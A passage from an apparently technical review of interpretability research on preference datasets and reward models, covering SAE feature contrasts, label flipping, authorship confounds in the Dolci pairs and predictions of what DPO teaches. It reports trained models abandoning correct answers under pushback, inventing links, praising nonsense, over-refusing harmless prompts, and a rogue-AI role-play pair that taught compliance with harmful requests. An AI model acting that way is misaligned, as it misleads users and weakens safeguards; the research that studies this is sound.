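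A high rating doesn't show whether a feature stands for safe or unsafe behaviour. GPT-4o described the top feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Unless 0.59 is an absolute value, though, the feature is nearly four times as active in chosen responses as in rejected ones, so that description is hard to believe. It may be active when a response names the harmful content in order to refuse. Another feature, listed among those linked to unsafe behaviour, has an explanation about avoiding harm. In one of its examples, the rejected response refuses to give tips for a stabbing move in the video game *Dark Souls*, so the feature may track needless refusals.

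The same ranking method works for other contrasts. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) studies models that score the steps of a solution. It compares samples where the score was exploited with normal ones and picks features by their *t*-statistics, which account for how much a feature varies within each group.

### Flipping and removing pairs

Li and colleagues used the 32 features to give each pair a safety score:

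$$\frac{P^{+}-N^{+}}{T^{+}} - \frac{P^{-}-N^{-}}{T^{-}}$$

*P* is the total activation of the features that were more active in chosen responses, *N* is the total activation of the other features, and *T* is the number of tokens. A plus sign marks the chosen response and a minus sign marks the rejected one. A high score means that the chosen response looks much safer than the rejected one.

They swapped the labels of the pairs with the highest scores, trained new reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. For comparison, they also swapped the labels of random pairs and of pairs with the largest gap in reward. These are the accuracies with 5% of the labels swapped.

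| Pairs swapped | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Largest reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Highest safety score | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Swapping the labels on 0.5% of the pairs (about 510) reduced the smaller model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 83.1%. Random swaps had almost no effect. Choosing which pairs to swap by reward gap also hurt safety, but did far more damage to chat.

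So the safety score finds pairs with a strong and specific influence on training, but the experiment doesn't show that the features had to come from a reward model. Movva and colleagues used a feature from text embeddings to choose which labels to flip, and flipping them also had a large effect on safety. Neither study tested both kinds of feature on the same pairs.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues removed the pairs with the lowest safety scores, which they considered noisy or mislabelled. Removing 4% raised safety accuracy to 94.2% for the smaller model and 96.5% for the larger one, compared with 93.0% and 94.3% after random removal. These gains are small and may partly be due to chance, since swapping 0.5% of the labels at random also improved the smaller model by 0.9 points.

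Some low-scoring pairs look mislabelled. In one, the chosen response explains how to use someone's personal information without getting caught. In others, the choice looks sensible. One prompt asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The chosen response gives writing advice, while the rejected one refuses to help with poisoning living beings. Removing pairs like this could teach a reward model to favour needless refusals. RewardBench's safety score includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but Li and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

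They also never removed a feature from the reward model to see whether the score changed, and they list such interventions as future work. They show only that the response that scored higher also strongly activated the top feature, though they write that it scored higher because of this activation.

### Building a small scorer from the features

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used features to build a scorer instead of explaining an existing one. Liu and colleagues took activations from ordinary chatbots, such as Gemma-2-9B, for which others had already published SAEs. For each feature, they calculated the share of chosen responses and the share of rejected responses that activated it at the last token, and subtracted one share from the other. They kept the 128 features with the largest difference towards chosen responses and the 128 with the largest difference towards rejected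 responses.

Counting how often a feature is active prevents a few extreme values from dominating, but it doesn't measure how strongly the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of chosen responses and 90% of rejected ones, but twice as strongly on the chosen ones. Its difference in frequency is zero, so Liu and colleagues' method would not select it, while its *SAFER* score could be as high as 0.33.

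To score a response, they projected its activation onto the 256 chosen directions and fed the results into a small network. They trained only this network, and required the chosen response to win by a margin γ:

$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma - (s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The scorer has less than 1% of the trainable parameters of the reward models in the comparison. With Gemma-2-9B, it was more accurate than all of them on pairs built from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and more accurate than most of them on two safety datasets. Each model trained on only about 1,000 labelled pairs, which favours a small scorer because larger reward models usually train on far more data.

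Liu and colleagues also used the scorers to filter training data. A chatbot wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, and the scorer discarded pairs it ranked the wrong way round. They then trained the chatbot on the rest with DPO. Across three chatbots, the results with the small scorer were at most 0.8 points below those with the best alternative, and sometimes slightly above. With test sets of around 1,000 pairs, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

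The small scorer therefore comes close to full reward models when labels are scarce. It is less clear whether the selected features are the reason, as Liu and colleagues' comparison of different inputs shows.

| Input to the scorer | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
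| SAE feature values | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

Selecting features helps, but random directions do only 1.4 to 2.9 points worse. Information about which response is better seems to be spread widely through the activation, so many sets of directions can recover most of it. A scorer that works well is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot has a distinct concept for each selected feature.

Some of the features do fit the task. Among the top ten for TruthfulQA, one is described as "WRONG, untrue remarks" and another concerns negation or disagreement. A third concerns jokes and pranks, and it might help detect false answers without representing truth.

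Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid choosing features by contrast. They put an SAE encoder in the middle of a language model, discard all the later layers and train the model to compute the score as a weighted sum of features:

$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

Here *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the value of feature *i* and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is its learned weight. Setting the feature to zero changes the score by exactly *z*<sub>*i*</sub>*w*<sub>*i*</sub>, so there is no need to estimate its effect or look for further effects in later layers. The feature descriptions can still be wrong, and this design gives no information about the features in existing reward models built in the usual way.

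### When both responses use the same neurons

Looking for differences between chosen and rejected responses could fail if a reward model processes both in nearly the same way. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, checked this in 54 small reward models trained on HH-RLHF. Some learned from its helpfulness pairs, some from its harmlessness pairs and some from both. The researchers studied neurons, the network's own units, instead of SAE features. They measured the typical difference in activation between the two responses as

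$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(a_j^{\text{chosen}} - a_j^{\text{rejected}}\big)^2}$$

where *a*<sub>*j*</sub> is the activation of neuron *j* and *n* is the number of neurons. The results for individual models range from 0.0012 to 0.0048. (The text gives 0.0082 for the harmlessness models, which is higher than any value in the table.) Tanwar and Atanasova call these differences small and conclude that mostly the same neurons process both responses.

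That is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. The paper doesn't give the usual size of an activation, and a difference of 0.003 would be large if most activations were around 0.005. An average can also hide a few important neurons. If 50 out of 10,000 neurons differed by 0.04 and the rest didn't differ, the result would be only 0.0028.

Even if the conclusion is right, two responses that activate the same neurons can still differ in their features. Suppose two neurons have activations of 0.5 and 0.3 on the chosen response, and 0.3 and 0.5 on the rejected one. Both neurons are active both times, but subtracting the second activation from the first gives +0.2 for the chosen response and −0.2 for the rejected one. An SAE can find a direction like this, while a search for neurons that are active on only one response would find nothing. When neurons overlap, comparing directions and strengths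 is therefore more useful than counting active units. Overlap is also a reason to test any selected feature by removing it, because small differences are easier to confuse with noise.

Removal also has pitfalls, as Tanwar and Atanasova's main experiment shows. In each model, they set the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation to zero. The table gives the average accuracy on three RewardBench tests before and after this change.

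| Test | Harmlessness models | Helpfulness models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy instruction-following | 17.8 → 35.4 | 87.4 → 69.0 |
| Prompts to refuse | 98.7 → 71.2 | 11.5 → 27.5 |
| Harmless prompts to answer | 5.8 → 32.8 | 91.4 → 70.1 |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons support one objective and suppress the other. But every number in the table moves towards 50%, which is what guessing would give. Zeroing a tenth of a network's most active neurons may just make its scores less informative, which would improve the results of a model that was nearly always wrong on a test. The researchers also found that scores bunched closer to zero after the removal. Zeroing random neurons had less effect, but those neurons tend to have lower activations, so zeroing them disturbs the network less. A better control would disturb the network equally without touching the selected neurons.

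The neurons selected for helpfulness and for harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets with the same distribution over layers. In the models trained on both objectives, removing the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while removing either unshared group lowered them by at most 1.2. The shared group is about twice as large as each unshared group, but that difference doesn't easily explain the harmlessness result.

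The researchers then copied activations for the shared neurons from the helpfulness and harmlessness models into the models trained on both. They recorded +1 when the two copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 when they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.5 for the shared neurons and +0.375 for random ones. On helpfulness tests, both averages were close to zero. At least for harmlessness, then, the same neurons can raise or lower a score depending on their activations, so a list of active neurons wouldn't show the direction of their effect.

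## Pairs from stronger and weaker models, or from right and wrong answers

Some preference pairs are labeled without anyone judging which response is better. Their builders decide beforehand to count a stronger model's response as chosen over a weaker model's. For problems with a checkable answer, they may instead mark a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected.

Neither method needs a judge, but both change what the contrast can reveal. If the label depends only on which model wrote the response, the average pair difference reflects how the two models write rather than anyone's preference. That includes accuracy and clarity, but also length, formatting and recurring phrases. If the label depends on the final answer, it records only whether that answer is right. A response can reach the right number through bad reasoning, or the wrong one through a single slip at the end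 of a good argument.

### Delta learning and the Dolci pairs

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for pairing a stronger model with a weaker one. It showed that preference training can improve a model even when the chosen responses are no better than the model's own, as long as they are better than the rejected ones. Similarly, a good student who copied mediocre essays would get worse, but could still learn how to improve by seeing how those essays differ from bad ones.

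*Decomposing the Delta* reports the same pattern for mathematical reasoning. Training Nemotron-8B to imitate solutions from s1-7B, a weaker model, made it worse, but DPO on pairs with s1-7B's solutions as chosen and s1-3B's as rejected improved it. DPO on verified right and wrong solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 gave a similar gain.

Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, uses this idea on a large scale. Ai2 (2026), which develops Olmo, has published the individual responses, so other researchers can look for features in them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ai2 built the pairs. In 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 pairs are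 conversations with several turns.

Even the judged pairs needed a deliberate gap in quality. The *Olmo 3* team first tried to improve its older judged dataset by using better models to write the responses, but this brought no gain. The team thinks this was probably because all the responses had become too good, so the chosen and rejected ones no longer differed in a useful way. Pairs built to preserve the difference worked much better. They also improved different skills from the Qwen pairs, so the team combined the two.

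### Differences between models and differences within a pair

*Decomposing the Delta* distinguishes two meanings of "a gap in quality". The generator-level delta is the difference in capability between the models that write the chosen and rejected responses. The sample-level delta is the difference in quality between the two responses in one pair. It can vary greatly across pairs from the same two models, because a large model sometimes writes a poor solution and a small model a good one.

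To measure the sample-level delta, the researchers had a language model, GPT-OSS-120b, rate each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- factuality, meaning that the solution uses the values and conditions given in the problem
- strategy coherence, meaning that the overall plan suits the problem
- step coherence, meaning that each step follows from the one before
- computational precision, meaning that the arithmetic is right
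- signal-to-noise, meaning that the solution contains little repetition or digression

The rejected responses always came from s1-3B, while the chosen responses came from one of six models. The average gap in step coherence grew from 0.96 points with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B, and the gaps on the other four measures also widened. DPO on pairs with chosen responses from stronger models led to larger gains in science and coding but hardly any further gain in maths, the subject of the training problems.

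The researchers attribute the gains outside maths to the wider quality gaps. They may be right, but all five gaps widened together, and other differences between the small and large models may have widened too. Six model pairs can't show which of these differences mattered.

In a second experiment, the researchers sampled solutions to 3,500 problems from a single model, Nemotron-4B, and built pairs with every combination of right and wrong answers. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on maths before DPO. Training on pairs with a right answer chosen over a wrong one raised this the most, to 73.0%, and training on pairs with two wrong answers raised it the least, to 71.9%. Even pairs with a wrong answer chosen over a right one improved the score.

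*Decomposing the Delta* concludes that correctness matters but that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. The wrong-over-right result also fits poorly with that explanation, because wrong answers presumably come with worse reasoning on average, so training a model to favour them should have made it worse. Quality ratings for these four sets of pairs could have settled the point, but the researchers don't report them. Some of the gain may come from DPO on this kind of text, whichever response is marked as chosen. A run with random labels would test that.

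The researchers also selected the pairs with the largest quality gaps from a set in which s1-32B wrote the chosen solutions and s1-3B the rejected ones. Training on 5,000 of these pairs gave scores on hard maths within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with all 16,500. Selecting by step coherence usually worked best or nearly best. But the 1,000 pairs with the largest gaps in step coherence overlapped by 87.1% with those selected for strategy coherence, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two qualities. It also lacks a comparison with 5,000 random pairs, which might have worked just as well.

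### When the label is the author's name

When one model writes every chosen response, its habits can pass for preferences. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how strong this effect is. Suppose the chosen model's responses have some property, such as bold text, with probability *p*<sub>*c*</sub>, and the rejected model's with probability *p*<sub>*r*</sub>. Someone who guesses the label from that property alone, and flips a coin when both responses or neither has it, will be right with probability

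$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 20%, guessing which model wrote a response from bold text alone is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference in how often they use bold text stays the same.

An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of its maths answers and 20% of its coding answers, while the smaller model does the reverse. With equal numbers of maths and coding prompts, each model uses headings half the time, so headings seem unrelated to the label. But within either subject, they predict the label 80% of the time.

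Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from an existing judged dataset and had various models write new responses. The differences in length varied greatly between model families.

| Chosen model | Rejected model | Chosen response is longer | Median difference (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 1B | 43.8% | −8 |
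| Several, with a judge | Several, with a judge | 55.3% | 64 |

The first row has the same two models as half of Dolci, but on different prompts. Dolci had a similar imbalance before filtering. *Olmo 3* reports that the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of Dolci's strong-over-weak pairs. It was at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs, so using a judge didn't remove the imbalance.

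Two models' answers can be easy to tell apart even when they are similar in length. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on 11 formatting features of answers to school maths problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and the symbols around the final answer. It reached an AUC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00, or perfect separation, for another. One of these was an OLMo 2 pair whose answers barely differed in length. A sparse autoencoder trained on such data could find a clear, easily described feature that predicts the label perfectly but reflects only where the model puts dollar signs.

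Models trained on these pairs seem to have learned some of the shortcuts. During DPO, they became better than models trained on the judged dataset at telling the chosen response from the rejected one, but they improved less on benchmarks. For a small OLMo 2 model, the judged dataset raised the average score by 4.8 points, while the five single-pair datasets lowered it by an average of 0.14. This conflicts with the good results that Geng and colleagues and the Olmo 3 team report. The judged dataset also had both a judge and more authors, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

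Curci and colleagues tested how much the number of models writing the responses matters. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and always marked the response from the higher tier as chosen. This method used no judge and did better than the average single pair of models for three of the four models they trained, though it still did much worse than the judged dataset. Using nine models dilutes each one's habits, but every label still depends on which models wrote the responses. Top-tier models wrote only chosen responses and bottom-tier models only rejected ones, so a habit common to the top tier would still look like a preference.

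### Separate centres, even before preference training

Any of these differences could appear in a model's activations. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) ran chosen and rejected responses from three datasets through Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The two groups of activations mostly overlapped, but their averages were clearly apart. This was already true of pretrained models, which had no preference training, and the distance between the averages was up to 40% larger after preference training.

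It made no difference whether the researchers used the average over the tokens, the token with the largest activations or the last token. But when the average included the prompt as well as the response, the groups became indistinguishable, presumably because the prompt is the same on both sides and dominates the average.

Galatolo and Beloucif report the size of the separation as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. Their values range from 2.63 to 3.75, and 0.8 is considered large. If responses formed two bell curves on a single scale with a *d* of 2.63, a classifier could sort individual responses with about 91% accuracy. The study's linear probes, however, picked the preferred response of a pair only about 58–80% of the time, and their accuracy was 5 to 15 percentage points lower when they classified responses individually.

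The usual interpretation of *d* doesn't apply here because the researchers computed it over whole activations. They don't give the formula, but if they divided the distance between the centres by the standard deviation of a typical entry, tiny differences, including those due to chance, would add up over thousands of entries. Two random groups of 500 activations each, with 2,000 entries per activation, would then have a *d* of about 2.8.

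Shuffling the labels is a good way to rule out chance. When Galatolo and Beloucif randomly swapped chosen and rejected labels and redrew their plots, the two groups' centres coincided. They don't report *d* for the shuffled data, but they ran a separate statistical test comparing the real labels with 200 shuffles, and the p-value was 0.05 or lower in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The activations of the two groups therefore differ in most cases.

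Shuffling the labels can't establish the researchers' conclusion that the separation "reflects genuine preference structure". Suppose chosen responses average 300 words, rejected ones average 200, and the model's activations track only length. The two groups' centres will be far apart. After shuffling, both groups average about 250 words and their centres coincide, as they would if the activations had tracked quality. The same happens if the groups differ only in who wrote them. Shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the texts at once, so it can't show which link produced the separation.

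A more informative control than randomising the labels would be to mark the longer response in each pair as chosen and measure the distance between the centres again. If the distance were as large as with the real labels, length alone might explain the result.

The probe may rely partly on response length. In Nectar, the dataset with the clearest separation, the two responses differed greatly in length in the pairs that the probe got wrong. On the other two datasets, the probe's errors were concentrated in pairs of similar length. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that these pairs involve the most subjective choices, but a probe that relied on length would also fail on them. They leave training on length-controlled pairs to future work.

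They did rule out the explanation that the models had memorised the labels. Llama 2 came out four months before Nectar, and its activations separated Nectar's responses about as well as the newer models' did.

The probes are still useful. A probe trained on 500 labelled pairs from HH-RLHF then labelled up to 50,000 more, and DPO on those labels worked about as well as DPO on 1,000 to 2,500 of the original labels. This shows that the probe had learned something correlated with the original labels, which could be quality, length or both.

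### Telling quality from authorship

The cleanest remedy is to take both responses to a problem from one model, as *Decomposing the Delta* did for its right and wrong answers. The researchers only trained on these pairs and didn't compare activations, so nobody has yet used them to look for concepts. Length could still interfere with the comparison, because a wrong answer may ramble or never reach a conclusion.

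Matching on length deals with that, either by discarding unequal pairs or by including length in a regression, as Movva and colleagues did. None of the four 2026 studies matched pairs deliberately. The OLMo 2 pairs in Curci and colleagues' data were roughly matched by accident, and the formatting results show that matching length isn't enough when the two responses have different authors.

Another check is to swap which model supplies the chosen responses. Blank and colleagues did this with the Qwen pairs to study what they call sycophantic agreement. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models changed them. A version of Olmo 3 without preference training changed its correct answers 12.5% of the time. After DPO, the rate was 38.1% (35% in the paper's text) with Qwen3-32B's responses as chosen, and 0.6% with Qwen3-0.6B's.

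The pairs contain almost no examples of this habit. Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations in Dolci in which a user corrects a fact, and none of them shows a model abandoning a correct answer. They also compared the difference in activations between the two responses in each pair with the change that DPO had made to the model. Removing the 60,000 pairs that best matched this change didn't reduce the habit. A trait of a response's author can therefore pass to the trained model even when no reader would notice it in the pairs, so a list of visible differences between chosen and rejected responses could miss it.

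It is less certain which trait the pairs taught. Qwen3-0.6B changed its answer after 0.6% of general objections, compared with 13.6% for Qwen3-32B. But when the objection named a particular wrong answer, the small model gave in slightly more often than the large one, 59.1% compared with 54.0%. The pairs may have taught the trained model to pick a new answer readily, more than to defer to the user. The swapped training also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 56.3% before DPO to 39.3%, partly because many replies were cut off before they gave an answer.

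A complete swap like this shows what training picks up, but it can't help to identify features. Reversing every label only reverses the sign of every pair difference. Separating quality from authorship requires a dataset in which each model sometimes writes the better response. As a simplification, suppose a feature's average pair difference is the sum of a part due to quality, *q*, and a part due to authorship, *a*. Then

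$$d_{\text{strong}} = q + a \qquad\qquad d_{\text{weak}} = q - a$$

where *d*<sub>strong</sub> comes from pairs in which the stronger model wrote the better response, and *d*<sub>weak</sub> from pairs in which the weaker model did. If bulleted lists have values of +0.9 and −0.7, then *q* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.8, so lists mostly mark the author. This assumes that the quality gap is about the same in both groups. A judge, or a check of the final answers, could find the pairs where the weaker model did better, but none of these studies carried out the comparison.

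The last check is to test a feature on pairs built in another way. Blank and colleagues did this for the trained habit. They had the same two Qwen models answer prompts from a different dataset, Tulu 3. DPO on the resulting pairs raised another model's rate of giving in from 11.4% to 27.0%, whereas Tulu 3's own judged pairs had lowered it to 7.0%. The effect therefore depended on which models wrote the responses and persisted when the prompts changed. A feature that marks quality should instead still predict the label when different models write the responses. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a separate probe for each dataset and report no test of one dataset's probe on another. Dolci would allow a similar test within one collection, by checking whether a feature found in the Qwen pairs predicts GPT-4.1's choices in the judged half.

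## Predicting what preference training will teach: the Dolci dataset

A feature that only identifies which model wrote a response may be a good predictor of what preference training will teach, even though it is a poor measure of quality. DPO trains a model to favour the chosen responses regardless of why they were chosen, so if Qwen3-32B's habits distinguish them from the rejected responses, the trained model is likely to pick up those habits.

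Bhalla and colleagues tried to predict such effects before training. Their June 2026 study comes from Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. They started with Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. They ran Dolci's roughly 260,000 pairs through this model and looked for SAE features that separated chosen from rejected responses. Then they trained the model with DPO and checked whether its responses had changed as predicted.

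The features therefore come from the model that will be trained on the pairs, whereas Movva and colleagues took theirs from a separate embedding model.

### From one reward to many concepts

The method rests on a standard description of preference training. Let π<sub>0</sub> be the starting model and *r* the reward. Training looks for a model π that earns a high reward without moving far from π<sub>0</sub>:

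$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

A larger β makes it more costly to depart from the starting model. The KL term is the average of log(π/π<sub>0</sub>) over the responses that π writes, so one can rewrite the whole expression as

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_*)\quad\text{where}\quad \pi_*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

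*Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one and doesn't depend on π. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the best choice is π = π<sub>*</sub>. The ideal trained model is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, a change known as an exponential tilt.

Suppose the starting model answers a question with a bulleted list 20% of the time, a list adds one point of reward, and β is 0.5. The tilt multiplies the odds of a list by e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.85, so the trained model uses a list 65% of the time.

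Bhalla and colleagues then treat the reward as a combination of concepts. If *c*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*,*y*) is a classifier's score for whether a response shows concept *i*, and the reward is the sum of the logarithms of these scores, then

$$\log\pi_*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i\log c_i(x,y)+K(x)$$

where *K*(*x*) depends only on the prompt. Each concept adds its own term. To guess what training will amplify, one can therefore look for concepts that the starting model already represents and that are stronger in the chosen responses.

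This is a reason to expect the method to work, but it doesn't prove that it does. The formula describes the best possible model, which one pass through a finite dataset may not reach. A tilt also can't create a behaviour that the starting model never shows, because it only multiplies existing probabilities.

Bhalla and colleagues assume that the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent. The algebra works without this assumption, since the logarithm of a product is always a sum. Independence matters when a developer removes one term and expects the rest to stay the same. If responses with tables usually have bold text too, a classifier for bold text will partly detect tables, and removing its term will reduce tables as well as bold text.

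When the researchers tried to reduce one of five kinds of formatting during training (bold text, em dashes, emojis, horizontal lines or tables), most methods also reduced the other four. Interventions with single SAE features affected the other kinds less, but they also removed less of the formatting overall. This may be because an SAE divides bold text into several features, such as one for each way of typing it, and an intervention on one feature misses the others.

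### Comparing features topic by topic

The SAE has about 65,000 features. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features that tend to be active on the same texts, which gave 814 clusters. The main text puts the SAE at layer 24 and includes web pages from FineWeb in its training data, while the appendix gives layer 20 and a different text collection, the Pile. Anyone repeating the study will have to ask which SAE they used.

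For each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score for a cluster is the average over the cluster's features. For example, if three of a cluster's ten features pass the 1% threshold only in the chosen response and one passes it only in the rejected response, the score is (3 − 1)/10 = +0.2.

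The researchers also sorted the pairs into 512 topics by the features active in either response, ignoring which one was chosen. A pair whose chosen response refuses to write a violent scene can therefore share a topic with a pair whose rejected response refuses. If they had sorted the pairs by chosen-minus-rejected scores, each topic would have shown a consistent preference simply because of the sorting method.

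For topic *k* and feature cluster *m*, the main statistic is a difference between two averages:

$$\Delta_{k,m}=\bar{u}^{\text{in}}_{k,m}-\bar{u}^{\text{out}}_{k,m}$$

where *ū*<sup>in</sup> is the average score for pairs in the topic and *ū*<sup>out</sup> the average for all the others. Subtracting the outside average removes dataset-wide differences such as length, but it also hides preferences that apply everywhere. If chosen responses use more bold text in every topic to the same degree, Δ is zero in all 512 topics, though DPO would probably teach the model to use more bold text.

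A raw difference doesn't show how much the scores vary. The researchers therefore also report Cohen's *d* and a two-sample test statistic, *z*, which divides Δ by its standard error:

$$z_{k,m}=\frac{\Delta_{k,m}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{in}}^2/n_{\text{in}}+s_{\text{out}}^2/n_{\text{out}}}}$$

Here *s* is a standard deviation and *n* is a number of pairs. Suppose Δ is 0.04 and both standard deviations are 0.2. Then *d* is 0.2, conventionally a small effect, whatever the size of the topic. But *z* is about 4 with 400 pairs in the topic, which is close to the median, and about 8 with 1,600. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but many share a template or a source. Goodfire therefore tells users of its public viewer for the dataset to rank results by *z* but not to read it as a literal significance test.

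The researchers also required the sign of Δ to agree between even-numbered and odd-numbered rows. This split-half check is a weak filter on its own, because there are up to 417,000 combinations of topic and feature cluster, and about half of those with no real effect would pass by chance. The paper then ranks the combinations that pass by the smaller of the estimates from the two halves, which gives more protection against chance results. Neither step protects against a pattern that comes from one repeated template, since copies would probably appear in both halves.

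The viewer offers another ranking for cases where a few extreme topics or features fill the top of the list. It subtracts the average for the topic and the average for the feature cluster, which leaves the part of Δ specific to the combination. In the standard version of this calculation, one adds back the overall average so as not to subtract it twice. An invented example has two topics and two feature clusters:

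| Topic | Refusal: Δ | Refusal: specific part | Links: Δ | Links: specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent fiction | −0.30 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Health advice | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.10 | −0.05 |

Refusal on health questions has a specific part of +0.05, although its Δ is negative. The chosen responses still lean away from refusal, but less than expected from the two averages, so someone who reads the specific part alone could get the direction of the preference wrong.

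Bhalla and colleagues also built a version that groups pairs by the features active in the prompt instead of the responses.

### What the R² of 0.9 measures

Bhalla and colleagues used each feature cluster's chosen-minus-rejected signal in Dolci to predict how DPO would change that cluster's activity in Llama-3.1-8B's answers. To measure the actual changes, they had the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after DPO, ran the SAE on both sets of answers and compared each cluster's activity. A straight line relating predicted to actual changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). The version that groups pairs by prompt reached an R² of 0.58.

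Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, presents this as predicting which behaviours DPO will amplify or suppress, but the test covered only one model and one dataset. It also measured SAE features rather than behaviours, and the features' descriptions may not match what the model does. The prompts came from the dataset used for training, so the figure doesn't measure how well the predictions hold for new kinds of request.

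The result also lacks a baseline. DPO is supposed to make a model's responses more like the chosen ones and less like the rejected ones, so even a crude predictor might do well. One could predict that every feature common in Qwen3-32B's responses will become more common, use differences in text embeddings, or ask a language model to read a sample of pairs and list what the chosen responses have in common. Goodfire argues that its approach is better than the last of these, because a language model has to guess what training will teach while Goodfire can "measure it directly", but it gives no figures for the comparison. If a crude predictor also reached 0.8 or 0.9, the SAE would still be useful for finding the relevant pairs, but accuracy would not be a reason to prefer its predictions.

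An R² for all the clusters together is also less informative about rare behaviours, which are the ones a developer is most likely to miss. Many of the prompt clusters contain only about 260 pairs, and the researchers suggest that the score of 0.58 is lower because clusters this small may not change the model noticeably. A developer can therefore trust a broad prediction, for instance that formatting will increase, more than a warning about one unusual kind of prompt.

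### What the pipeline found in Dolci

GPT-5-mini wrote a description of each cluster, and the researchers looked through the examples for anything odd. They found several things that Dolci's builders probably did not want.

The most serious case involves harmful requests in a fictional setting. One prompt asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a dealer who will supply a substance in discreet packaging. The chosen response plays along, and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, the model was more willing to help when a user asked, for a thriller, about illegally modifying a handgun.

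DPO on Dolci made Llama-3.1-8B and two Olmo models refuse fewer harmful requests, and DPO on the Tulu 3 pairs did the same for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The trained models also refused fewer harmless requests, including some that only sound dangerous. So part of the change was a general drop in refusals, which made the models more useful in some cases and less safe in others.

Three other findings are much narrower:

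- When users asked for resources on sensitive subjects, the trained model gave many more links. The researchers checked by hand and found that it had invented nearly all of them.
- When users offered profound-sounding nonsense about physics, the trained model praised them. The starting model had answered neutrally.
- In a group of fan-fiction requests, characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. The chosen responses write the scene in detail, the rejected ones politely decline, and the trained model wrote such stories enthusiastically.

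Nobody would have thought to test for the fish stories, so they are the best argument for searching a dataset without deciding in advance what to look for. The links are a more useful discovery. A judge who doesn't click on a link may take it as a sign that the answer is well researched, and the model then learns to add links without doing the research.

These cases don't show how often the pipeline is right, because the researchers picked them for being interesting and don't report how many equally high-ranked combinations led to no change in behaviour. They also wrote the test prompts for the physics and fan-fiction cases from the clusters they had found, so those results provide little evidence about whether the habits spread to other subjects.

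The pipeline may also miss behaviours that are not visible in the pairs. On general tests for sycophancy, Bhalla and colleagues' starting model already scored high, and DPO changed little. Apart from the physics cluster, they found few clearly sycophantic examples in Dolci. These findings would not have led anyone to predict the sharp rise in abandoned correct answers that Blank and colleagues observed after DPO on Dolci's Qwen pairs, though the two groups used different models and tests.

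### Four ways to block a lesson

If a developer finds an unwanted concept before training, there are several ways to stop the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues compare four:

- Data filtering removes the pairs, or just the words, in which the concept explains the preference.
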